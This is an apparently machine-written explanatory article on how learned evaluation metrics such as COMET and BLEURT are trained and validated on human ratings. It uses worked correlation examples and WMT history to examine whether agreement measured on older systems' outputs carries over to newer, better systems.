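# Learned evaluation metrics validated only on the outputs of current systems

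## How a learned metric is trained and validated

An automatic evaluation metric is a function that scores the quality of a computer system's output, such as a translation, a summary or an image. Researchers would rather have people rate the output, but human rating is slow, expensive and, as Scialom and Hill point out in *BEAMetrics* (2021), hard to replicate. Older metrics follow a fixed rule. BLEU (2002), for example, counts the short runs of words that a machine translation shares with a human translation of the same sentence (the reference).

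A learned metric scores outputs with a trained model instead of a fixed rule. Its developers train the model on outputs that people have already rated, so that it learns to predict the rating. The model can then score any output, including those no person has looked at. BLEURT, for example, is the language model BERT trained further on human ratings of translations. A language model that scores answers, or picks the better of two, does the same job and is called a judge. Developers use such scores to compare systems, to choose among candidate outputs, and sometimes to train the next system.

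People can only rate outputs that already exist, so the ratings used to train a learned metric, and the further ratings used to test it, come from systems available at the time. The metric is then used to score later systems, which may be much better and may make different kinds of errors. The usual test measures how well the metric agrees with people on the older outputs, but it does not establish how far to trust the metric's scores on the newer ones.

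### From human ratings to training data

The process is easiest to see in machine translation, because WMT, a yearly conference in that field, has publicly compared metrics since 2008. Competing systems translate the same sentences, people rate the translations, and the ratings are made public. *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics* (2022) describes two protocols that WMT has followed in recent years.

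In direct assessment, a rater sets a slider between 0 and 100 to show how adequately a translation conveys the original. According to *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020), the organisers in 2019 used control items to filter out bad ratings and standardised each rater's scores, since some raters score more generously than others. A system's score was the mean over all its translations, typically from about 1,500 to 2,500 ratings.

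The other protocol is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which professional translators mark every error and its severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score. *Remedy* (2025), which presents a metric trained on such data, treats MQM as the more reliable of the two for good translations, because crowd workers' ratings may miss fine distinctions. The protocol for human ratings may also need replacing as systems improve.

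COMET (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) is a widely known metric that learns from rated translations. It builds on XLM-RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on text in many languages, which converts the source sentence, the candidate translation and the reference into three lists of numbers. COMET multiplies and subtracts these lists element by element to show where the candidate differs from the other two, and a small network turns the result into one predicted score. Training adjusts the model to reduce the squared difference between the predicted score and the translation's rating. If the rating is 0.8 and the predicted score is 0.6, the squared difference is 0.04.

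A learned metric can be trained on several kinds of label. Rei and colleagues trained one version on about 173,000 translations that people had corrected by hand, using the amount of editing needed as the label. They trained another on 12,000 customer-support messages with MQM marks, which deducted 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 10 for a critical one, with an adjustment for sentence length. A third version learned only from comparisons, using pairs of translations of the same sentence from WMT's direct assessments in which one scored more than 25 points above the other. Training pulls the better translation closer to the source and the reference than the worse one, by at least a set margin.

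Neither kind of training rewards a metric for responding correctly to a fault that is absent from the rated outputs, and the reward is very small if the fault is rare. *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* (2023) describes these metrics as supervised by "human judgments of past machine translations". The same paper notes that, in systematic comparisons, trained metrics tend to correlate better with human judgments than fixed rules do. That is a good reason to use them, but judgments of past translations may not prepare them for new kinds of fault.

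### Measuring agreement with people

To validate a metric, researchers let it score outputs that people have also rated, and compute how well the two sets of scores agree. Suppose four translations of one sentence have these scores:

| Translation | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| a | 90 | 0.90 |
| b | 70 | 0.60 |
| c | 60 | 0.70 |
| d | 20 | 0.30 |

Pearson correlation measures how close the two columns are to a straight-line relationship. To calculate it, one takes each translation's human score minus the human average and its metric score minus the metric average, multiplies these two differences, and adds up the products for all translations. Dividing that sum by the square root of (the sum of squared human differences times the sum of squared metric differences) gives a result between −1 and 1. Here it is 0.95. The human and metric scores can be on different scales because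 only relative differences affect the result.

Kendall correlation depends only on the order of the scores, not on the distances between them. Four translations make six pairs. Human and metric scores order five of these pairs the same way (concordant pairs) and order one pair, b and c, differently (a discordant pair). Kendall's tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, which here gives (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order, 5/6 or 0.83. Without ties, tau equals twice the accuracy minus one.

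Pearson correlation can change when tau does not. If the metric had given the poor translation d a score of 0.59 instead of 0.30, no pair would change order, so tau would stay at 0.67, but Pearson correlation would drop to 0.74.

Converting tau to accuracy makes published figures easier to interpret, since a tau can sound more or less impressive than it is. On English-to-German translations from WMT 2019, Rei and colleagues report a tau of 0.43 for the version of COMET trained on comparisons and 0.25 for BLEU (their formula counts a tie in the metric's scores as an error). This means COMET put the better translation first in about 71% of pairs and BLEU in about 62%. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), who examine language-model judges in the evaluation of search systems, note that even a tau of 0.84 between two rankings leaves about 8% of system pairs in the wrong order. It matters a good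 deal which pairs those are, and Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, object that tau penalizes swapping the two best systems no more than swapping the two worst, and ignores how far apart the swapped systems were.

All of these measures apply at two levels. Segment-level agreement compares scores for single outputs. System-level agreement averages each system's scores over many inputs and then compares the averages, as Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) set out formally in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*. For example, people might score system A's outputs for three sentences at 80, 70 and 60 and system B's at 50, 40 and 30, while the metric gives A 60, 70 and 80 and B 30, 40 and 50. Both sets of scores average 70 for A and 40 for B, so system-level agreement is perfect. But within each system the metric ranks every pair of outputs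 in the opposite order from people, and tau over all 15 pairs of outputs is only 0.20. Dietz and colleagues warn of a similar pattern in real evaluations, where judges rank systems almost perfectly but agree weakly with people on individual labels.

A metric can also correlate well with human scores at the segment level and still rank systems wrongly. Suppose people give system A an average of 71 and system B an average of 70, on outputs that range from 20 to 95, and the metric matches their scores except that it adds 2 points to every output from B. The extra points barely lower the segment-level correlation, but they put B ahead of A. *JuStRank* (2025), a study of language-model judges as rankers of systems, argues for testing judges on whole systems because a test on single responses that ignores which system wrote them can miss a bias for or against particular systems.

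System-level figures are computed from few data points. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) uses WMT data from 2023 and 2024, with between 557 and 1,976 segments per language pair but only 12 to 26 systems. Twelve systems make 66 pairs of systems, and many of these test a metric very little because one system is much stronger than the other and the two are easy to rank.

### From today's outputs to tomorrow's

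This kind of validation produces a measure of agreement with human ratings, such as a correlation of 0.9. People usually infer from it that the metric will also score later and better systems correctly. They seldom state this inference, perhaps because it seems so natural. A model that tracks human ratings over thousands of varied outputs has presumably learned something about quality in general.

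Dietz and colleagues describe this problem, under the label "Old Systems", as one of a series of recurring faults in the use of language-model judges. Researchers test a judge on legacy systems and then claim that it will work on future ones, which the test did not check. In a short follow-up, *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz points out that using a judge assumes that the agreement measured on one population of systems carries over to the population it will grade. Dietz writes that reported correlations "expire as system populations shift", and that scores outside the validated setting "are extrapolations". Scialom and Hill had already called in 2021 for metrics to be tested continually on recent systems, arguing that better outputs are harder to grade.

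Translation researchers sometimes test a metric on newer systems than those it was trained on. Rei and colleagues trained on comparisons from 2017 and 2018 and tested on systems from 2019. They repeated the test with only the top 10, 8, 6 and 4 systems, because earlier metrics had done badly among the strongest. *Dynamic Meta-Metrics* (2026) uses ratings from 2021 to 2024 for fitting and keeps those from 2025 for the final test. Splitting by year is a harder test than holding out a random fifth of the sentences from the same years, which would leave the same systems in both the training and test sets. The gap is still only one year, so these tests support claims about gaps of about that length.

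An old validation can still be useful. Thomas and colleagues recall a worry that old test collections from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, would treat new neural search systems unfairly, because those systems might retrieve documents that nobody had judged. The worry was reasonable but premature. They attribute the long life of these collections to the format, a query in and a list of documents out, which has changed little over decades. Systems that write answers change faster, in length, density of links and use of images, and the human labels collected for them can go "stale". Judging an old validation therefore requires asking what has changed in the outputs and whether the metric's agreement with people depended on it.

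Four separate changes are possible. The outputs may contain error types that the metric never learned to penalise. The base rate, the share of correct outputs, may have moved. The spread of quality may have narrowed. Developers may also have optimised their systems to score well on the metric.

### An error type that the metric hardly penalises

A small model shows how a metric can pass its validation with a serious defect. Let an output have F fluency errors and C content errors, where a fluency error is something like a grammar slip and a content error something like a wrong number. True quality counts both equally:

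Q = −(F + C)

The metric counts fluency errors in full and content errors at a tenth of their weight:

M = −(F + 0.1C)

If F and C vary independently across outputs, the correlation between Q and M depends only on the variance of each kind of error in the data. The covariance of Q and M is the variance of F plus 0.1 times the variance of C. The variance of M is the variance of F plus 0.01 times the variance of C.

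Suppose the outputs come from systems that write clumsily, so that F has variance 9 and C has variance 1. The covariance of Q and M is 9.1, the variance of Q is 10 and that of M is 9.01, so the correlation is 9.1/√(10 × 9.01), or 0.96. Now suppose later systems write smoothly and differ mainly in whether they get the content right, so that F has variance 1 and C has variance 9. The covariance falls to 1.9 and the variance of M to 1.09, so the correlation is 1.9/√(10 × 1.09), or 0.58. The correlation falls even though the metric is the same and the variance of Q is still 10.

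| | Mostly fluency errors vary | Mostly content errors vary |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of F, variance of C | 9, 1 | 1, 9 |
| Variance of true quality | 10 | 10 |
| Correlation, right weight on C | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correlation, a tenth of the weight | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Correlation, no weight on C at all | 0.95 | 0.32 |

The last three rows show why the early data hardly reveal the missing weight. In the left-hand column, a metric that treats content perfectly and one that ignores it differ by only 0.05. Real ratings are also noisy. Thomas and colleagues cite a finding that judges agreed with themselves only 76 to 85% of the time when they rated two near-identical documents for the same information need. If rating noise in the example has the same variance as quality itself, the perfect metric scores 0.71 on the early data and the defective one 0.68. With 500 rated outputs, chance alone moves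 a correlation by about 0.02 either way. The people running the validation also have no perfect metric for comparison, so a score of 0.68 gives them no reason to suspect a defect.

Training on the early data does little to correct the defect. After the averages are matched, the defective metric differs from true quality by 0.9C. This gives a mean squared error of 0.81 out of a total variance of 10, so learning to treat content errors properly could reduce the error by at most 0.81. On the later data, the same defect produces an error of 7.29 out of 10, so training there would strongly favor correcting it.

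The damage is clearest when the metric is used to compare two systems. Suppose an older system averages 3 fluency errors and 1 content error per output, and a newer one averages 1 fluency error and 4 content errors. True quality is −4 for the older system and −5 for the newer, so people would prefer the older one. The metric scores the older system −3.1 and the newer one −1.4, which puts the newer one well ahead.

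### Base rate, spread and optimisation

A metric can also become misleading when the share of correct outputs changes, even if its error rates on correct and incorrect outputs stay the same. For example, an automatic pass/fail checker might wrongly fail 10% of correct outputs and wrongly pass 30% of incorrect ones. If 40% of a system's outputs are correct, the checker passes 54% of them (0.9 × 40 + 0.3 × 60), overstating the system's accuracy by 14 points. If a later system gets 95% right, the checker passes 87%, understating its accuracy by 8 points. The reported score has therefore risen by 33 points, while true accuracy has risen by 55. The checker's fail verdicts have also become much less reliable, since 9% of the early system's failed outputs were actually correct, compared with 73% of the later system's. Yet the checker's overall agreement with people has risen from 78% to 89%, so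 a team that tracked only agreement would not notice the problem.

A narrower spread of quality lowers a metric's agreement with true quality even when the metric has no defect. If a metric returns true quality plus a random error of variance 1, its correlation with quality is 0.95 on a mixed field of systems where quality has variance 9. If the weak systems drop out and the variance of quality shrinks to 1, the correlation falls to 0.71, though the typical error on a single output is unchanged. The metric has become less useful for telling the remaining outputs apart, and more outputs per system or a finer metric would help. But the drop is no evidence that the outputs contain faults the metric cannot handle. Separating the two explanations requires looking at the size of the metric's errors or holding the spread constant, as the two-error example does.

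Unlike the other changes, optimisation pushes a system's outputs in a particular direction, towards higher metric scores. A validation set normally comes from systems whose developers were not aiming at the metric, so its outputs hit the metric's blind spots only by accident. Once developers train a system on the metric's scores, or keep the highest-scoring of many candidate outputs, they favour outputs that exploit those blind spots. In the two-error example, a change that removes one fluency error and adds nine content errors raises M by 0.1 and lowers Q by 8. Such outputs might never appear in an ordinary sample, but a search for high values of M would find them. A system can even contain the metric, as Thomas and colleagues report of a search entry that reordered its results with the same judge that would grade it.

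### Overconfidence and imperfection

A learned metric does not have to be flawless to be used. Thomas and colleagues think that some gap between any evaluation and what users want is inevitable, even when the labels come from the users themselves. A team whose metric has a correlation of 0.6 on current outputs makes no mistake if it reports that figure and relies on the scores accordingly. Overconfidence means claiming more than the validation tested. It is more likely with an excellent metric than with a mediocre one, because people seldom extrapolate from a correlation of 0.3.

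Collecting more metric scores does not remove bias in the metric. Gao and colleagues compare two ways of estimating the difference between two systems. An estimate from human ratings is unbiased but noisy, because ratings are few. An estimate from a metric alone has very little noise, because the metric can score any number of outputs, but it includes any bias the metric has. Scoring 50,000 outputs instead of 500 makes the error bars ten times narrower, but they may be centered on the wrong value.

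Thomas and colleagues recommend that researchers document an evaluation's "valid operating range", the conditions under which someone has tested it, such as task types, response formats, subject areas and user groups. The two-error example suggests also documenting the mix of faults in the rated outputs. The result from the early data would then be reported as a correlation of 0.96 with human ratings on outputs that differ mainly in fluency. A team about to grade fluent systems with uncertain content could tell from the note about fluency that it needs new ratings.

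## The BLEURT test of training on poor outputs and scoring good ones

Researchers can simulate the arrival of better systems with ratings they already have. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) made an early attempt in *BLEURT*. They worried that a metric trained on ratings from 2015 might fail to tell the best systems of 2019 apart, so they trained theirs mostly on badly rated translations and tested it mostly on well-rated ones.

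### How BLEURT learns

Unlike COMET, BLEURT looks only at the candidate translation and the reference and ignores the source sentence. Its training has three stages.

BLEURT starts from BERT, a model trained on a large amount of text to fill in hidden words. BERT represents the reference and the candidate together as one list of numbers, and an added layer turns that list into a score.

For the second stage, Sellam and colleagues took 1.8 million sentences from Wikipedia and made about 6.5 million altered versions. They hid some words and had BERT fill the gaps, or translated the sentence into another language and back. In about 30% of cases they also deleted words at random. From "The river floods the valley every spring", gap-filling might produce "The river floods the town every spring", and deletion "The river floods every". No one rated these pairs, so BLEURT learned to predict the outputs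 of existing tools, such as the BLEU score, the probability that a translation model would turn one sentence into the other by way of French or German, and a classifier's prediction of whether one contradicts the other. Sellam and colleagues had no outputs from future systems, so they wanted this stage to cover as many kinds of difference as possible.

Only the last stage uses human ratings. It adjusts the whole model to fit them, by the same squared difference as COMET.

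### The skewed split

The experiment used data from WMT 2017, whose organisers had collected 15 scores for each translation, so that the ratings were almost perfectly repeatable. Sellam and colleagues divided the translations into ten equal bins by rating, from B = 1 for the worst to B = 10 for the best. They then kept each translation with a probability that depends on its bin and on a skew factor α:

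training: 1/B^α

test: 1/(11 − B)^α

At α = 0, no translations are removed. At α = 1, the training set includes all of the worst bin, half of the next and a tenth of the best. At α = 3, it includes one in eight translations from the second-worst bin and one in a thousand from the best, while the test set reverses these proportions, with all of the best bin and one in a thousand from the worst. The last column below is calculated from the rule.

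| α | Share of the 5,344 training records kept | Approximate number | Expected share from the worst bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5,344 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 50.7% | 2,710 | 20% |
| 1.0 | 30.3% | 1,620 | 34% |
| 1.5 | 20.4% | 1,090 | 50% |
| 3.0 | 11.9% | 640 | 84% |

The test compared BLEURT, with and without the synthetic stage, to two metrics that are not trained on ratings: BLEU computed on single sentences, and BERTscore. BERTscore measures how close BERT's representations of the candidate's words are to those of the reference's words.

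On the ordinary WMT 2017 test, the two versions of BLEURT performed almost equally well. Kendall's tau averaged 0.625 with the synthetic stage and 0.598 without it, which means they ordered about 81% and 80% of pairs correctly. BERTscore reached 0.533 and sentence-level BLEU 0.324. Skewing the training data made the difference between the two versions much larger. Without the synthetic stage, BLEURT fell below BERTscore at α = 1.0 and below sentence-level BLEU from α = 1.5, while the version with it fell below these baselines only at α = 3.0. The ordinary test alone would have given a developer little reason to prefer the version with the synthetic stage.

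### What else the skew changes

Raising α also shrinks the training set, and BLEURT without the synthetic stage does badly when ratings are scarce, whatever their quality. The same paper shows this on a different task, describing database entries in English. The plain version needed about 1,560 of the 4,677 rated sentences to beat the older metrics on most measures. With the synthetic stage, 836 were enough to compete with them. In the skewed test, the plain version dropped below BERTscore at a similar size, about 1,620 training records, and below BLEU at about 1,090. The tasks differ, so the similarity proves little, but the synthetic stage may have helped as much by making up for scarce ratings as by preparing BLEURT for better translations.

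Training on a random sample of the same size would have distinguished between these explanations. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017) had already used such a control for ADEM, a learned metric for replies in Twitter conversations. ADEM's training replies came from three dialogue systems and from people, and its Pearson correlation with human scores was 0.44. Removing one of these four sources from training lowered the correlation to an average of 0.37, and removing a random quarter of the replies instead lowered it to 0.38, so most of the loss came from having less data. On replies from the missing source alone, the correlation averaged only 0.13, but the paper reports no control for that result.

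BLEURT's results on WMT 2019 also suggest that the size of the training set matters. Sellam and colleagues had 147,691 training records from earlier years. The plain version reached a tau of 0.332, compared with 0.338 with the synthetic stage and 0.300 for BERTscore built on the same kind of BERT. So a real change of year did not cause the collapse seen in the skewed test, possibly because ratings were plentiful or because a year's progress is much milder than the artificial skew.

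The skew also narrows the range of quality in the test set, which lowers correlations even for a sound metric. Agreement fell for every metric as the test skew rose, including BLEU and BERTscore, which were not trained on ratings. If quality followed a bell curve, the sampling rule at α = 3 would cut its variance in the test set to about 30% of the original, enough by itself to lower a correlation of 0.80 to about 0.59. Metrics can still be compared fairly at any one test skew, because Sellam and colleagues varied the training and test skews independently, so the range of quality is the same for every metric. But the test set also shrinks from several thousand pairs to a few hundred at α = 3, so small differences between metrics there mean little.

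A more basic limit is that the good translations in the test came from the same generation of systems as the bad ones in training. A 2017 system may have earned a high rating because the sentence was easy, and its remaining faults may be milder forms of those in the training data. A later system may make mistakes that appear in neither set. Subject to the reservation about sample size, BLEURT's result supports the claim that the metric can extrapolate to higher ratings than those it was trained on, but it does not show that the metric can handle new types of error.

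*UNION* (2020) gives some evidence that the choice of synthetic damage matters for particular error types. UNION is a metric for machine-written stories that learns to tell human stories from damaged copies. When its developers left repeated phrases and sentences out of the damage, its correlation with human labels fell from 0.69 to 0.47 on a set containing stories with repetitive plots. On a set with incoherent stories, the correlation changed little, from 0.51 to 0.53. The first set had only 43 stories, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but as expected, it occurred on the set with the kind of error left out of the damage.

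Synthetic training is thus a good defence against faults that developers think to include. *Re-evaluating ADEM* (Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2019) found that simply reversing word order could distort ADEM's scores, a weakness that holding out one ordinary dialogue system at a time was unlikely to reveal. *MetricX-24* (2024) reports that learned translation metrics still could not reliably detect duplicated text, missing content or fluent but unrelated translations. Adding a fairly small number of synthetic examples to the training data improved its metric on such faults.

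### Scoring each generator separately

In *OpenMEVA*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) varied the system that wrote the outputs. They collected stories from five generators, ranging from a basic neural model of 2014 to a 2020 version of the language model GPT-2 with added common-sense knowledge. Each generator wrote 200 stories modeled on a collection of five-sentence everyday stories and 200 modeled on a collection of longer stories written to prompts. Five people rated every story. The table gives Pearson correlations with their ratings for UNION and for perplexity, which measures how predictable a story's words are to a language model. The signs are set so that higher is better.

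| | All five together | Seq2Seq | Plan&Write | Fusion | GPT-2 | GPT-2 with added knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNION, short stories | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Perplexity, short stories | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| UNION, longer stories | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Perplexity, longer stories | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

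Every figure for a single generator is lower than the pooled figure beside it. The table does not quite support Guan and colleagues' conclusion that the metrics generalise poorly. Pooling rewards a metric for telling strong generators from weak ones, while scoring each generator separately removes that advantage and usually narrows the range of quality. The table also has no familiar generator for comparison, because neither metric trained on stories from any of the five. UNION trained on human stories and damaged copies of them, and the language model behind the perplexity scores trained on human stories alone.

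With 200 stories, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.07, so most of the differences between generators could be due to chance. UNION's correlations of 0.32 and 0.10 on short stories differ by more than chance would usually produce, but the higher one is for the newest generator, so newer outputs were not simply harder to grade. UNION achieved 0.41 on a mixture of stories from five generators, and a team choosing among several stories by one new generator should not expect a correlation that high.

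### Changing where the training examples come from

*LCEval* (Sharif, White and colleagues, 2019), a study of image captioning, kept the test captions fixed and changed which systems supplied the training examples. The metric learns to distinguish human captions from machine captions by their similarity to human-written references, and its score is the estimated probability that a person wrote the caption. It can therefore be trained without ratings, using only labels for whether a person or a machine wrote each caption.

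Sharif and colleagues trained three versions of the metric on the same human captions, each with machine captions from a different system. Each of the three had 88,656 training examples, so the comparison controls for size, which the BLEURT experiment does not. A fourth version used all the machine captions. They tested how well each version agreed with human ratings on 7,996 captions, and how often it preferred the same caption in a pair as people did.

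| Source of machine captions in training | Kendall's tau with human ratings | Correct, machine against machine | Correct, human against machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show and Tell, the weakest system | 0.421 | 69.7% | 86.7% |
| Show, Attend and Tell | 0.417 | 69.7% | 85.2% |
| Adaptive Attention, the strongest | 0.403 | 67.7% | 89.7% |
| All three | 0.418 | 65.4% | 90.1% |

They had expected captions from the strongest system to produce the best metric, but the metric trained on them had the lowest tau. They conclude that a metric must be trained on bad examples as well as good ones. The evidence for this is weak, because the gap in tau is only 0.018 and, with 1,000 pairs in each category, each percentage can vary by about 1.5 points by chance. On pairs of one human and one machine caption, training on the strongest system's captions worked better than training on the weakest system's, perhaps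 because the metric learned finer differences between human and machine captions.

At least for these three systems, the source of the training captions made little difference to agreement with human ratings. This is mildly reassuring about training on weak outputs, but the experiment did not simulate progress, because the test captions were the same mixture throughout. They included machine captions from other systems, and nobody selected them for quality.

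The source of training data can matter much more. *Poor Man's Quality Estimation* (2023) trained a model to predict automatic metrics' scores for translations without seeing the reference. Trained on one English-to-German system, the model lost only about 2 to 3% of its correlation on most other systems. The exception was the small model T5-small. A predictor trained on T5-small's own translations reached a correlation of about 71%, while one trained on the other system's translations reached 43.8%, or 19.8% if it also used internal data from the translation system. The range of the test set cannot explain that gap, since all these predictors scored T5-small's output. The targets were automatic scores, so the result concerns transfer between systems, not agreement with people.

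### Which of these tests survived

*Evaluation of Text Generation*, a survey from the same year as BLEURT (2020), described the synthetic stage as improving robustness to quality drift, a stronger claim than the experiment could support. In later work on story metrics, UNION's developers varied the quality of the test data but not the training data, building eight test sets that each favoured a different level of quality. MoverScore, which compares the meanings of words in a candidate and a reference, did much better on the set with the most poor stories than on the set with the most good ones. Perplexity did the reverse, so the choice between metrics can depend on how good the outputs are.

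*CTRLEval* (Ke, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) used four quality-biased test sets and also scored four text generators separately. Its metric takes its scores from an existing language model and is not trained on ratings, so there were no training ratings to skew.

BLEURT's developers returned to splitting the data by year. In *Learning to Evaluate Translation Beyond English*, Sellam, Pu and colleagues (2020) trained on WMT ratings from 2015 to 2018 and tested on those from 2019. They left the synthetic stage out of their multilingual version because early experiments with it were inconclusive. In *Learning Compact Metrics for MT*, Pu, Chung and colleagues (2021) used synthetic damage again, this time to train smaller metrics. They made 80 million damaged sentence pairs in 13 languages, had a large metric score them, and trained the smaller metrics to reproduce the scores. They too tested on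 the next year's WMT data.

Translation researchers have less need to skew their data artificially, because WMT provides new systems and new ratings every year. With enough systems, they can also track a metric's accuracy from the earliest systems to the newest, as *Evaluating Automatic Metrics with Incremental Machine Translation Systems* (2024) does.

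## Do translation metrics hold up as translation systems improve?

Each year, developers submit their metrics' scores for that year's translations to WMT's metrics task, which is the longest natural record of how metrics perform on new systems. Metrics can be trained only on ratings from earlier years, so every edition tests them on newer systems than those in their training data. *Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2019), for example, compared 24 submitted metrics and 11 standard ones on 233 systems in 18 language pairs.

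People use metrics to rank translation systems, to score single translations, and to identify translations that need no correction. A metric can work well for one of these uses and badly for another, so a result about one may not apply to the others.

### How the ratings changed

WMT's raters originally ranked competing translations of the same sentence. In 2017 the conference switched fully to direct assessment, in which raters score each translation on a slider from 0 to 100. From 2021 the organisers of the metrics task used MQM instead, which they considered more reliable for good translations. *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2023) lists the MQM weights: 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, and 25 for a passage too garbled to annotate. A translation with one major error, one minor error and a missing comma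 gets 6.1 points. A system's score is its average number of points per segment, so lower is better.

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) uses a cheaper protocol, error span annotation (ESA), for 14 of its 16 language pairs. Raters mark errors without naming their type, then set a slider on which 66% means "good" and 100% "perfect". *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announces a new "contrastive" protocol, whose name suggests that raters will compare translations with each other. The WMT26 conference is scheduled for 28–29 October (WMT, 2026), so its results are not yet out.

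The organisers have also changed how they measure agreement, from rank correlation to Pearson correlation in 2014 and later to pairwise accuracy. A drop in agreement from 0.8 one year to 0.7 the next is therefore no evidence that metrics got worse. Comparing metrics within a year is safer, because the outputs and ratings are the same for every metric.

BLEU's history shows that a metric's agreement with human judgments can depend heavily on the kind of system it scores. BLEU's formula has hardly changed since 2002, yet *Tangled up in BLEU* cites a review in which its correlation with human judgments, on translation between English and German, changed every year from 2006 to 2016. The correlation was low for most of 2006 to 2012, possibly because there were strong rule-based systems at the time, which tended to get low BLEU scores. In the three years before 2020, most entrants were neural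 networks, and most metrics correlated well with human judgments. So agreement can rise as systems improve, if the metric happens to suit the newer systems.

### The dispute over the strongest systems

Ma and colleagues worried that metrics could no longer rank the best systems. For each language pair, they computed the Pearson correlation between metric and human scores over all systems, then over only the top N by human score, for smaller and smaller N. On English-to-German, BLEU's correlation was 0.969 with all 22 systems, below 0.5 with the best 10, and negative with the best 6 or 4. Correlations for the standard metrics showed a clear downward trend in seven language pairs, as did those for most of the submitted metrics. Ma and colleagues concluded that, if the human ratings were sound, BLEU was no longer reliable for judging the best systems.

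BLEU is not trained on human ratings, so outdated training data cannot explain the fall in its correlation. The correlation also did not fall for English-to-Czech or English-to-Russian, and for English-to-Chinese it rose as the weaker systems were removed.

In response, *Tangled up in BLEU* reported in 2020 that the pattern did not follow translation quality. The best systems came close to human performance in four language pairs, but the correlation fell in only two of them, German-to-English and English-to-German. It stayed level in English-to-Russian and rose in English-to-Chinese. The correlation also fell in English-to-Kazakh, where even the best systems were far from human quality.

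The same paper replaced the shrinking top N with a fixed-size rolling window. It computed the correlation over the worst N systems, then moved the window up one system at a time until it reached the best N. On German-to-English with N = 4, BLEU's correlation with human judgments was 1 for the systems ranked 2 to 5 and −1 for those ranked 1 to 4. The two windows share three systems, so this is possible only if those three were almost tied and the fourth system in each window determined the sign. ESIM, a metric trained on human ratings, showed the opposite pattern. Larger windows gave steadier correlations but no consistent trend with system quality.

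The reply showed that 10 to 15 systems per language pair were too few to tell whether metrics work well on strong systems.

### How close scores and few systems produce the fall

The same pattern appears in a small example where the metric is equally accurate on weak and strong systems. Its score for each of eight systems is off by exactly 2 points.

| System | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
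| Human score | 50 | 56 | 62 | 68 | 74 | 75 | 76 | 77 |
| Metric score | 52 | 54 | 60 | 70 | 76 | 77 | 74 | 75 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.98 for all eight systems, 0.94 for the best six, 0.79 for the best five and −0.60 for the best four. The metric's errors are as large for system A as for system H, so the drop in correlation does not show that the metric fails on good translations.

The correlation is still 0.96 among the weakest four systems, so having only four systems is not enough to cause the collapse. Those systems are 6 points apart, and an error of 2 points cannot reverse their order. The best four are only 1 point apart. If many systems were spread evenly over those four quality levels, with the same errors, the correlation would settle near 0.49. It would be lower because the systems differ less in quality, an effect known as range restriction.

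With few systems, the correlation also varies by chance around that level. Of the best four systems, two received 2 points too many and two received 2 points too few, which can happen in six ways. The correlation among these four is −0.60, 0.12, 0.49 (in two of the six cases), 0.75 or 0.96, depending on which two scored too high. With all eight systems, it is 0.98 in every case.

The metric's errors are no larger on the best systems, but it is still little help to a team choosing between G and H. Ma and colleagues were right that a high correlation across systems of widely varying quality does little to show whether a metric can guide such choices.

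### Outliers and pairs of systems

One very weak system can produce a high correlation almost by itself, so *Tangled up in BLEU* proposes removing outliers before computing Pearson correlation. The method finds each system's distance from the median human score, then multiplies the median of those distances by 1.483 to get a unit. It removes any system more than 2.5 units from the median. In the example above, the median score is 71 and the median distance is 5.5, so the unit is about 8.2. System A is 21 points below the median, or about 2.6 units, so the method removes it.

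The choice of systems strongly affected the correlations between metrics and human judgement in the 2019 data. Removing two outlier systems from English-to-German lowered BLEU's correlation from 0.97 to 0.81, and that of YiSi-1, which compares word meanings using a pretrained language model, from 0.99 to 0.92. YiSi-2, a version that uses the source sentence in place of a reference, dropped from 0.92 to −0.01. It had given the worst system a low score, but its other scores were unrelated to human judgement. Removing outliers can also hide a real mistake. In Gujarati-to-English, most metrics overrated the outlier, and removing it raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97.

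Developers usually compare two systems at a time, so the paper also examined 1,362 pairs of systems. When one system's BLEU score was significantly higher, but by no more than 3 points, people found no significant difference in more than half the cases. When the gap was 3 to 5 points, about a quarter of the pairs were still of similar quality. YiSi-1, ESIM and the character-based metric chrF made fewer errors than BLEU. But more than half of each metric's errors were shared by all five metrics studied, so agreement among several metrics is weaker evidence about a new system than it appears.

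### Six years of one commercial system

*Evaluating Automatic Metrics with Incremental Machine Translation Systems* dealt with the shortage of systems by tracking Google Translate from May 2018 to March 2024. Its data cover 12 translation directions among English, German, Italian and Chinese, with 1,371 sentences per language, mostly from news. The researchers collected translations weekly and kept about one version a month, leaving 56 to 63 versions per direction.

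Nobody rated these translations for the study. Instead, the study assumes that newer versions of a system are better, since companies commonly test changes with people before releasing them. A metric counts as correct when it gives the newer of two versions the higher score. The study compares only versions less than a year apart, because versions further apart would be too easy to rank.

| Metric | All directions | Into English | From English |
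|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 73.9% | 66.6% | 71.6% |
| COMET-20 | 72.5% | 66.1% | 74.6% |
| chrF | 71.4% | 74.5% | 57.8% |
| BLEU | 68.2% | 71.7% | 57.3% |

Guessing would give 50%. COMET-20 learned from WMT ratings from 2017 to 2019. Much of the test material is newer than that, and COMET-20 still did slightly better overall than the fixed rules. The result depends strongly on the language, though, and the fixed rules did better on translation into English.

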